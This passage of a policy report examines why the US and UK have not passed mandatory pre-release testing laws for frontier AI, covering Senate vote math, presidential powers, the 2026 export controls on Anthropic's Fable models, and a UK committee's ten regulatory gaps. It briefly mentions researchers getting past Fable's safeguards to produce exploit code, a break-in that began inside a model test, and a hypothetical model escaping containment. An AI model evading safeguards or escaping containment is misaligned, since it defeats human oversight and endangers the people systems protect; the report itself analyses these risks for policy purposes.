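But a freeze would also stop states from writing stronger laws for three years, which is a long time in this field. It would block the Californian proposal to station auditors inside AI companies, for example. Companies would lobby Congress to extend the freeze before it ended, and advocates would then have less to offer in return.

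In September, 20 organisations wrote to Senate leaders with three minimum conditions for a federal law. They said the government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards, independent audits should be mandatory, and states should remain free to add their own rules. Signatories of the letter, published by ARI (2026), include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They warn against trading strong state laws for "weaker federal standards". Taken literally, their third condition would also rule out a deal in which the industry accepted strong federal standards in return for a ban on stricter state rules.

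The companies can reasonably reply that a model is the same product in every state, and that Congress regulates aircraft safety nationally for a similar reason. If a federal test were thorough, a second one in Illinois might add little. Safety groups could accept this and still worry that a test that is thorough in 2027 will be out of date by 2029, and that a state might be able to fix that faster than Congress.

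This dispute can defeat a testing requirement even if most senators want one. For example, the Senate might divide into the following groups, with invented numbers.

| Group | Senators | Vote on tests that leave states free | Vote on tests that override state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want tests only if states stay free | 40 | Yes | No |
| Want tests only with an override | 25 | No | Yes |
| Want tests either way | 15 | Yes | Yes |
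| Oppose mandatory tests | 20 | No | No |
| **Total in favour** | | **55** | **40** |

Eighty senators want mandatory tests, but neither bill has the 60 votes it needs. The first group has 55 senators, so a compromise would have to win over five from the second group without losing any from the first. A three-year freeze is meant to do that, but it could easily get fewer than 55 votes if it annoys both groups.

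### Who would be in charge

The bills also give the job to different departments. Warner and Cantwell would build on the Commerce Department, which already runs CAISI. Hawley and Blumenthal prefer the Energy Department, and Lieu and Moran would give emergency powers to Homeland Security. The main dispute in the Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks was who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts, while Cruz later told the Senate that he wanted independent judges.

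Part of this disagreement is practical. An aide to the Commerce Committee's Democrats told Roll Call that testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon might need national security experts, while an outside group could test whether AI agents deceive their operators. A law could use both kinds of testers.

Dividing the work between committees is harder. A committee that oversees an agency can question its officials and influence its future powers, so members care which agency runs a programme. In the House, several committees can claim parts of a broad AI bill. Obernolte chairs a science subcommittee, while the Judiciary Committee has its own claim to preemption of state law. The Judiciary Committee's AI subcommittee held a hearing on preemption in September 2025, which its chair, Darrell Issa, called "perhaps the last" before a markup, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025).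 One witness, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested that Congress could choose between a general moratorium and a narrower override of frontier model rules, but more than a year later it had passed neither.

### Divisions inside both parties

Republicans disagree about whether there is a problem to solve. Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" in September and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson wanted companies to police themselves. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax" but wanted industry to design the rules first, perhaps with a certification scheme like those for quality management. Hawley wrote in the Washington Post that testing should be mandatory before models are released.

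Preemption also divides Republicans. Cruz wants a national rule partly to help companies compete with China. Blackburn helped defeat the moratorium, and Maloy wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. Both are defending the old Republican principle that Washington should leave states alone, and they would be hard to win over to a bill that overrides state laws, however good its tests were.

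Democrats are more united on the need for rules, but they disagree about what to concede to get them. Klobuchar negotiated with Cruz and Thune over a draft that would override state laws, while Cantwell stayed outside the talks and criticised a light approach. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a "rocky road ahead" after Cantwell raised her concerns in public. The talks had stalled by the end of the month.

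The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI, although some House Democrats disliked her bill because of the three-year freeze.

### What changes in January 2027

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it has not passed expires. Sponsors can introduce the same text again the next day, but committees have to start over.

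Democrats will then choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee and turn her framework into a bill, and a Democratic Speaker could bring a testing bill to a House vote, which Johnson did not do. Cruz would no longer be able to stop a bill by cancelling a markup. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI executives were already bracing for a Democratic Congress in early October.

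The new chairs can also investigate without the president's consent. For example, a committee could demand OpenAI's records of the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in and question its executives under oath. This could give Congress some of the details about test times and access that companies and agencies have kept private, though it would not make anyone test a model.

The number of votes needed to pass a law will stay the same. If Democrats held 51 Senate seats and all backed a bill, they would need nine Republicans to end debate and 16 to override a veto. In the House, a majority of 218 would need another 72 votes to override. Hawley is an obvious candidate to help in the Senate, but Tillis is retiring. Any senator, including Cruz, will still be able to object to a fast-track request. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but the president could still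 veto the bill.

Trump might not veto every bill. He asked Congress for a national framework in March, and the accord he signed in September says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. He would probably be most willing to sign a bill that overrides state laws and requires fairly little of companies. Many Democrats would see that as a bad trade, especially if they expect a more sympathetic president in 2029. Republicans who want to override state laws may never again have a president who wants it as much as Trump does, which could make some of them more willing to accept mandatory tests in exchange.

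## Can a US president require testing without a new law?

A US president probably can't order AI companies to test their models before release, because no statute clearly gives the president that power. But in June 2026, the Trump administration held models back without such a statute. It used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and two weeks later OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. Neither company had a published standard to meet or an obvious way to appeal.

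### What the existing statutes allow

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. For the same reason, a president would need authority from a statute to require testing of AI models.

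In May 2026, Ball and Frazier considered three existing laws that a president might use to require testing. They quickly dismissed the Communications Act of 1934 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents mostly use for sanctions on foreigners. Courts would probably think that applying either to an American company's model stretched the law too far.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer. It lets the president pay for the production of critical materials, collect information about the country's industrial base, and make companies put defence contracts first. Officials could perhaps use the power to collect information to ask Alder, the fictional developer, how its model Kestrel did in the company's own tests. It would be much harder to argue that they could demand a copy of Kestrel or forbid its release.

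President Biden used the Defense Production Act's information power in his executive order of October 2023. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. No company had to pass a test or wait for approval, but critics still accused Biden of stretching the act. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before any court had ruled on it, so nobody knows whether even this fairly modest reporting duty was lawful.

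A president has more freedom to set conditions on what the government buys. For example, the government could refuse to buy any model that CAISI had not tested, but a company could avoid that condition by selling only to private customers.

### Free speech and slow rules

Even a statute requiring approval before release would face two objections in court. One is that it restricts speech. Lawyers call a government order that stops speech before publication a "prior restraint", and American courts almost never allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that publication would damage national security.

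It is unclear whether a model counts as speech. In 2000, in a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way programmers read code, so the argument for protecting them is weaker. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still recommends that any licensing scheme for weights include First Amendment protections.

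The Supreme Court described such protections in a 1965 case about film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland*. A censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the law did not protect it. Anthropic's proposal that an agency have to sue a developer follows a similar principle.

A duty to test a model and report the results is much less open to this objection than a power to block the model's release, because the developer can still publish it. The objection is probably strongest for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights, while a company that runs a closed model on its own computers is selling a service. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

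The other objection is that agencies make rules slowly. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain its final decision, and a court can strike down a poorly justified rule. After Biden signed his order, the Commerce Department took about ten months to propose a rule requiring regular reports from developers. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order, and by then OpenAI had released several stronger models.

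The Supreme Court has also made it harder for agencies to rely on vague statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of major economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Congress could solve most of these problems by passing a clear statute that lets an agency update its tests quickly, but the free-speech objection would remain because the First Amendment also limits Congress.

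### The dispute over the June order

Mythos made officials want earlier access to new models. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21, 2026, and the White House had already invited leading AI executives. Trump rejected the draft hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

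The draft allowed officials up to 90 days to review a model. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Sacks dropped his opposition once the limit was 30 days. The two versions were otherwise nearly identical, so the opponents' main gain was a shorter wait. In the earlier illustration, each 30 days defers about $0.57 billion of Anthropic's sales, so cutting 60 days could keep a company of that size from deferring another $1.1 billion.

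Trump signed the new version in private on June 2. It does not rely on a particular statute, developers choose whether to take part, and section 3(c) states that it creates no mandatory licence.

Two other clauses in the text published by the White House weaken that promise. Section 5(a) leaves agencies' existing legal powers as they were, so the order did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls ten days later. Section 5(c) gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. If Alder shared Kestrel and officials took 90 days instead of 30, Alder could not sue them for breaking the order's time limit.

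After the review, the developer may give the model to "trusted partners", but Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't define these partners or limit how long they can have the model before everyone else.

Reactions to the order differed over whether the system it set out should have been mandatory. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order had the basic parts of a workable system but should have made it mandatory. The lobbying firm BGR called a voluntary framework a workable starting point in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

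### The export controls on Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work. On June 12, the government sent the company a letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

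The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China, but never one this broad. American law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order could apply to Anthropic's staff.

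This power avoids slow rulemaking because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual public comment requirement and from most court review. Anthropic could still have argued that the order violated the Constitution, but it complied and negotiated.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, every one it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

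Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, so its account needs some caution. But it is the most detailed one available, because officials at first gave the company only verbal evidence, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

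The government could reimpose the controls. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". Anthropic's next release therefore depends partly on a private letter whose conditions Congress never voted on.

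### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect to need officials' approval for each customer. On June 26 it gave access to only about 20 companies, all with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

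OpenAI was following a request, not an export-control order, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so refusing would have been risky. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it saw the limited preview as the fastest way to a wider release and wanted "a repeatable process" for later models. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress.

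Both delays were shorter than the 30-day review in the June order. Fable was unavailable for about 19 days, and OpenAI waited at least 12 days for permission to release GPT-5.6 widely. The lack of warning probably did more damage than how long the delays lasted. A business that started relying on Fable on Wednesday lost it on Friday evening, and nobody could say when the model would return.

### The unpublished framework

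The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House decided not to publish the framework, although the order classifies only the tests of hacking skill and the threshold for covered models.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During a review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and a detailed log of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single agency in charge.

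The framework excludes open models. Intentionally or not, this lets the government avoid the hardest free-speech question, but it also leaves out the models that nobody can recall after release.

The secrecy creates practical problems. In September, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) included one description of the frontier model definition, in which the government was telling developers they would know when they were making such a model. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry worries that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be joining. The large developers at least know what officials expect, which is why *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) criticises the arrangement.

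Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but it doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision or how a company can challenge it. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for key documents from the White House's cyber office, and the two sides reached an agreement in the case in September. In early November the office still refused to release the documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

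### Is this a licensing system?

Critics on the left, such as the Center for American Progress, and on the right call this informal system de facto licensing. Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes approval schemes for AI, argues in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* that the informal system may be worse than a formal one like the Food and Drug Administration's. A drug company can at least find out which rules it must follow, read the reasons for a decision and appeal.

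The table compares the two cases with what a company could normally expect from a formal licence.

| Feature of a formal licence | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | No; officials acted three days after release | In practice, for the wider release |
| Published standard | None | None |
| Written reasons | A letter without specific details, according to Anthropic | None published |
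| Time limit for a decision | None announced | None announced |
| Appeal | Private negotiation | Private negotiation |

"Licensing" describes the GPT-5.6 case well. The Fable case was closer to a product recall, followed by a licence to return. Neither case shows that every frontier developer now needs permission, especially as the framework doesn't cover open models.

Londoño also suggests that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Fable is poor evidence for this, because Anthropic had worked with American and British government testers on its safeguards for weeks before the launch. Cooperating did not protect Anthropic, which is more worrying for other companies than retaliation for refusing would be.

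Some critics suspect the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The Brennan Center notes that a federal judge found that label an unconstitutional abuse of power. But the government restricted OpenAI two weeks after Anthropic, although it had no similar quarrel with OpenAI, and the Amazon report gave officials a reason to act when they did. Allies of the administration deny that the quarrel played any part. The public evidence can't settle the question, which would have been easier to answer if the government had published criteria.

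Defenders can argue that the government may need to respond to a security threat before an agency can finish a rule. The government acted within three days of Fable's release, Anthropic added a safeguard, and the model was back in less than three weeks. Lutnick presented the outcome as the result of two weeks of joint work, according to Fortune (2026). Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic had also spent months describing the model's hacking skills as dangerous. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought the company had practically written the government's legal case for it.

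Speed is an advantage only if officials act on the right threat. If Anthropic's tests are correct, attackers could have got the same help from models that stayed on the market. The order also applied only to foreigners, though an American criminal could have used the same trick. That limit makes sense for fitting an export-control law but not for addressing the danger. The emergency order that Anthropic proposes, which would lapse unless a court upheld it, could be just as fast.

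### Does informal power make a law more or less likely?

A president who can already hold back a model has less need to ask Congress for a testing law. Some companies may also prefer the informal system. Suppose a statute would delay every release by 30 days, while under the informal system officials delay some releases by 60 days and the rest not at all. A company with friends in the White House might expect officials to delay one in ten of its releases, an average of 6 days per release. A rival that has quarrelled with the Pentagon might expect them to delay seven in ten, an average of 42 days. Only the first company would expect shorter delays on average than under the statute.

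| Company | Average delay under the informal system | Delay under the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.1 × 60 = 6 days | 30 days |
| Rowan | 0.7 × 60 = 42 days | 30 days |

Alder would rather keep the informal system and Rowan would rather have the law. Just Security's article on the "chokepoint state" similarly argues that big companies confident of their access to the White House could gain more from influencing its decisions than from a comprehensive law.

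But averages don't account for how uncertainty makes planning harder. Alder has to book computing power and promise launch dates to customers, so it might prefer a guaranteed 30-day wait to a small chance of losing a model without warning. It may also worry that its political allies will lose the next election.

Some evidence suggests that the events of June had this effect. By the end of the month, some people in the industry longed for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Anthropic asked for "strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers when it announced Fable's return. Even Londoño, who is at a libertarian think tank and still considers approval schemes undesirable, now wants Congress to set up a system with clear limits.

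The two companies' support for a law is weaker evidence than it looks, because both had reasons for it before the export controls. OpenAI published its proposal for mandatory federal tests on June 2, ten days before the government acted against Fable. Anthropic had already called for a power to block unsafe releases. OpenAI made a stronger request in September, after the Hugging Face break-in, which could explain that request even without the events of June.

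It is also hard to show that informal power has reduced the pressure on Congress. Ball and Frazier recommended voluntary testing partly because it could prevent a mandatory system. But members introduced new testing bills after the export controls, and several senators demanded information about the framework. The bills also failed to pass for other reasons, including the dispute over state laws.

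The effect on the president may matter more. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Trump would have to sign that law, or Congress would have to override his veto. The law would give him a clearer legal basis for holding back models, but he has already shown that he can do that without one, and it would impose limits he doesn't face now.

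## Why has the United Kingdom not passed a testing law?

The UK has no testing law because its government has never introduced one. Labour promised binding rules for the biggest AI developers in 2024 but put them off the following year, when it was trying to attract American investment and stay on good terms with President Trump. In December 2026 ministers still opposed compulsory testing, mainly because they feared American companies would keep their newest models out of Britain.

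Most of the obstacles that stop bills in Congress don't exist in Britain. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass the bills it wants, and Labour won more than 400 of the 650 seats in 2024. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but can't stop them, and by convention it doesn't block a bill the governing party promised in its manifesto.

### From promise to delay

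Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for the coming parliamentary session, ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". But they did not include an AI bill among the roughly 40 they planned to introduce.

In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding and to turn the AI Safety Institute, then part of his department, into a separate public body. The agreements covered testing by the institute, so the bill could have moved Britain from step one to step four of the ladder.

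The government's priorities changed early in 2025. In January it adopted an action plan for using AI to increase economic growth. In February it and the United States refused to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. A few days later Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, which narrowed its original 2023 remit. The change did not reduce the institute's legal powers, because it had none. The Guardian reported later that month that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration.

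The same newspaper reported that by June 2025 Kyle wanted a larger bill that also dealt with copyright, and that it would have to wait for the next King's Speech in 2026. Musicians and authors were then fighting the government over AI companies' use of their work, and the Lords had repeatedly defeated ministers on the subject that spring. Adding copyright meant the bill would affect every publisher and record label in the country, rather than the few companies affected by a short bill about testing.

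The plan for compulsory tests then lapsed under Prime Minister Keir Starmer. In a Lords debate on June 4, 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one speaker complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated" over AI safety. The speaker thought Britain was afraid of holding back growth and saw Europe as a warning.

It is hard to say how much each reason mattered. Pressure from Washington explains the timing of the first delay well, but the copyright dispute was a domestic problem, and ministers made it worse by combining copyright with safety testing.

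Without a new law, Britain relies on existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. The medicines regulator can check software that reads X-rays, for example, but no regulator has the job of finding out whether the fictional model Kestrel can break into a network. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, argued in a December 2025 debate that regulators can audit a service that people provide, but have no comparable way to enforce the rules when an AI tool provides it (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

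### Who is in charge now?

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished the technology department, according to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026). This prompted an urgent question in the Lords about funding and strategy. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, moved to the Cabinet Office and gained a seat at the cabinet table. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, took over a department that includes science and innovation. A new AI taskforce under Lord Vallance reports directly to Burnham.

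AI now has more senior attention than before, but it is less clear who would write a testing bill. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Some of the confusion was visible in September, when Narayan (2026) replied to Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons business committee, who had written to ask about the government's approach. Narayan said that he had not sent his cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before, and that the full range of interventions was still "under consideration".

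Narayan sounded more willing to act the next month. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but also said no country could deal with these challenges alone. On December 6, Reynolds ruled out a testing duty.

### The argument from lost access

Reynolds told the BBC that the law should not require independent testing before release. He said the danger was that Britain would take a legal step and, as a result, lose "access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

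He argues that the leading developers are abroad, that a British testing requirement could make them withhold their models, and that Britain would lose more from that than it would gain from the tests.

Some of Reynolds's remarks were about laws to slow AI development, which a British law could hardly do when most of the work happens in America and China. A duty to let AISI test a model is a much smaller demand and needs its own assessment.

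### Can Parliament regulate foreign developers?

Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries do this with most products. A car made in Japan has to meet British safety rules before anyone can sell it in Britain, although Parliament has no power over the factory.

British law already covers foreign technology companies in some areas. The Online Safety Act applies to websites abroad that have many British users. In his October speech, Narayan boasted of standing up to "the richest man in the world" and having the British position "upheld in practice". He was apparently referring to Elon Musk and the sexualised images that people had made with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. The episode shows that a foreign developer will change a product to suit Britain, although it is weak evidence of how one would react to a month's delay,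 since removing a feature that produces such images does a company little harm.

At least one developer is based in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, though its American parent company could move sensitive work elsewhere.

Reynolds is right that a British law would do little about what happens before a sale. Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, is based in San Francisco. Parliament could set conditions for selling Kestrel to a British bank, but British inspectors could not enter Alder's offices to check how it isolates Kestrel during a dangerous experiment. The break-in at Hugging Face began inside an American company's own test, so a law about products sold in Britain would probably not have prevented it.

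### Would companies keep their models out of Britain?

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith, who opposes wider government powers over AI companies, blames regulatory friction.

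Britain had no frontier testing law, so the 7% of releases that arrived late or not at all must have other causes, which could include data protection rules or a company's choice to launch in its largest market first. The EU has such a law, and its figure is only four percentage points higher. If Britain copied the European rules and companies reacted the same way, about four more releases in every hundred would arrive late or not at all. The true number could be higher, because Britain is a smaller market and companies lose less by skipping it, or lower, because the EU's other strict technology laws may cause some of its delays.

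A rough calculation shows how much bargaining power Britain has. The British economy is about 3% of the world's. If Anthropic earned that share of its $17 billion in quarterly revenue there, Britain would be worth about $2 billion a year to the company:

$17 billion × 0.03 × 4 ≈ $2 billion

A company would be very unlikely to give that up to avoid a test, especially one that AISI already carries out by agreement. But it could delay its British launch quite cheaply. In the earlier example, a 30-day wait for a new model defers $0.57 billion of sales worldwide. If only British customers had to wait, the company would defer about $17 million:

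$0.57 billion × 0.03 ≈ $17 million

So Alder would probably release Kestrel in America on schedule and in Britain a month later. This delay is milder than the loss of access Reynolds described, but it still weakens the case for the law, because attackers in other countries could use Kestrel against a British hospital while the hospital's security team waited for it.

Parliament could avoid most of this with a narrower duty. For example, it could require Alder to give AISI access to Kestrel no later than it gives access to CAISI or its first outside customers, without making Alder wait for a result. Reynolds's argument is much stronger against a rule requiring approval before release than against this one.

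Even if Britain passes no testing law, its access to American models depends on decisions made in Washington. The most serious interruptions of 2026 came in June, when the American government held back Fable and GPT-5.6. Ministers could still reasonably conclude that they should avoid giving American companies or officials another reason to leave Britain out.

### What would a loss of access cost?

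The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, making the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. If a testing law delayed all of that growth by one month, output would be about £3 billion a year lower than otherwise:

£38 billion ÷ 12 ≈ £3.2 billion

The £3 billion figure is far too high an estimate of the law's cost, because businesses could keep using the models they already had. It is also based on the top of the committee's range. Still, a minister responsible for growth has good reason to take even £300 million seriously.

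Delaying access to new models also harms security, because defenders who get a model late have less time to find weaknesses before attackers do. In two pilot programmes, government experts used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments, according to a statement to Parliament by Narayan (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Burnham told MPs on November 30 that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

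Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if the UK creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report described by Constantin. AISI recently used such access to find that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

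The better the voluntary system works, the less a law can add and the more easily it can do harm. Suppose American companies release ten important models in a year and AISI tests nine of them by agreement. A legal right of access would let it test every model that companies still offered in Britain. If the companies responded to the law by withholding one of the ten, AISI would still test nine. If they withheld two, it would test only eight.

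That calculation treats all models as equally important, which favours the voluntary system. The one model a company doesn't want tested may well be the most dangerous of the ten. The calculation also counts tests without measuring what happens afterwards. AISI's early access doesn't oblige a company to fix anything, and the committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

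Keeping early access has taken effort, even without a regulator. Narayan told Parliament in October that ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the American government "to retain access" for AISI. They succeeded, and the institute was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But if ministers have to negotiate again for each generation of models, access is uncertain with or without a testing law, and the current arrangement is less secure than Reynolds's argument implies.

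The companies also sound less hostile to regulation than the argument assumes. In a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham said he had spoken directly with the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked Congress for mandatory tests. They could still object to a separate British test because it would mean more work for a small share of their sales, but leaving the country over it would embarrass them.

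### The committee's ten gaps

In October Byrne's committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee reported on November 18. Seven of its eleven members belong to the governing party.

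The table lists the ten gaps that the MPs found, with an example of each for Alder and Kestrel.

| Gap in British law | Example |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm or risk | No threshold settles whether Kestrel is too good at hacking to release |
| No legal power to obtain models | Alder can refuse to let AISI test Kestrel |
| No independent check of safety claims | Alder can call Kestrel safe without an outsider confirming it |
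| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Alder's staff can use Kestrel before anyone else has examined it |
| No safety evidence required before release | Alder need not submit test results to anyone |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Alder can keep quiet if Kestrel escapes from a test |
| No power to restrict or halt a release | Ministers can ask Alder to wait but can't order it to |
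| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Alder can publish Kestrel's weights with no extra checks |
| Weak liability and redress | A hospital harmed by Kestrel may struggle to get compensation |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | An engineer who reports a danger may risk losing a job |

The committee recommends action on all ten gaps. Filling three of them would create a strong testing law. A power to obtain models would let AISI test Kestrel whether or not Alder agreed, independent verification would stop Alder from being the only judge of its own safety claims, and a power to halt a release would give a bad test result some consequence. But officials could hardly use the power to halt releases fairly until somebody filled the first gap by defining an unacceptable risk. The MPs think the government, answering to Parliament, should make that decision, rather than companies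 or testers.

They also suggest a general duty on developers to prevent harm. British workplace safety law has worked similarly since 1974. It requires employers to protect people as far as is reasonably practicable, and leaves much of the detail to regulations and guidance. A general duty would go out of date more slowly than a list of tests. However, Alder might not find out whether it had done enough until somebody took it to court, which would be too late if the harm were a catastrophe.

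The report also partly supports Reynolds. It accepts that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, and says domestic law will need an international agreement alongside it.

Other parliamentarians want different things from an AI law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is mainly about discrimination, privacy and redress. It criticises the lack of a single body to coordinate AI regulation, and developers' ability to pass liability on to smaller organisations that use their products. These are serious problems, but pre-deployment tests for hacking or weapons skills would not solve them. A government that tried to satisfy both committees in one bill could repeat Kyle's experience with copyright.

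Burnham adopted some of the business committee's ideas on November 30, when he announced four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and using AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI laboratories. He also quoted a letter he had received the day before, in which AISI warned that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the institute was highly uncertain about this.

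Byrne asked Burnham whether the companies would go along with the principles, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that the principles came from his conversations with the companies. Six days later, Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test. The two positions are compatible if independent verification is voluntary or comes from an international agreement, but Alder could refuse voluntary verification.

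Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, also argued for testing that week. In a speech in Doha on December 5, she called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, and compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She wanted this to become an established requirement, which would not necessarily require an Act of Parliament. But the law requires safety checks on both aircraft and medicines, so the comparison fits poorly with opposition to a legal duty.

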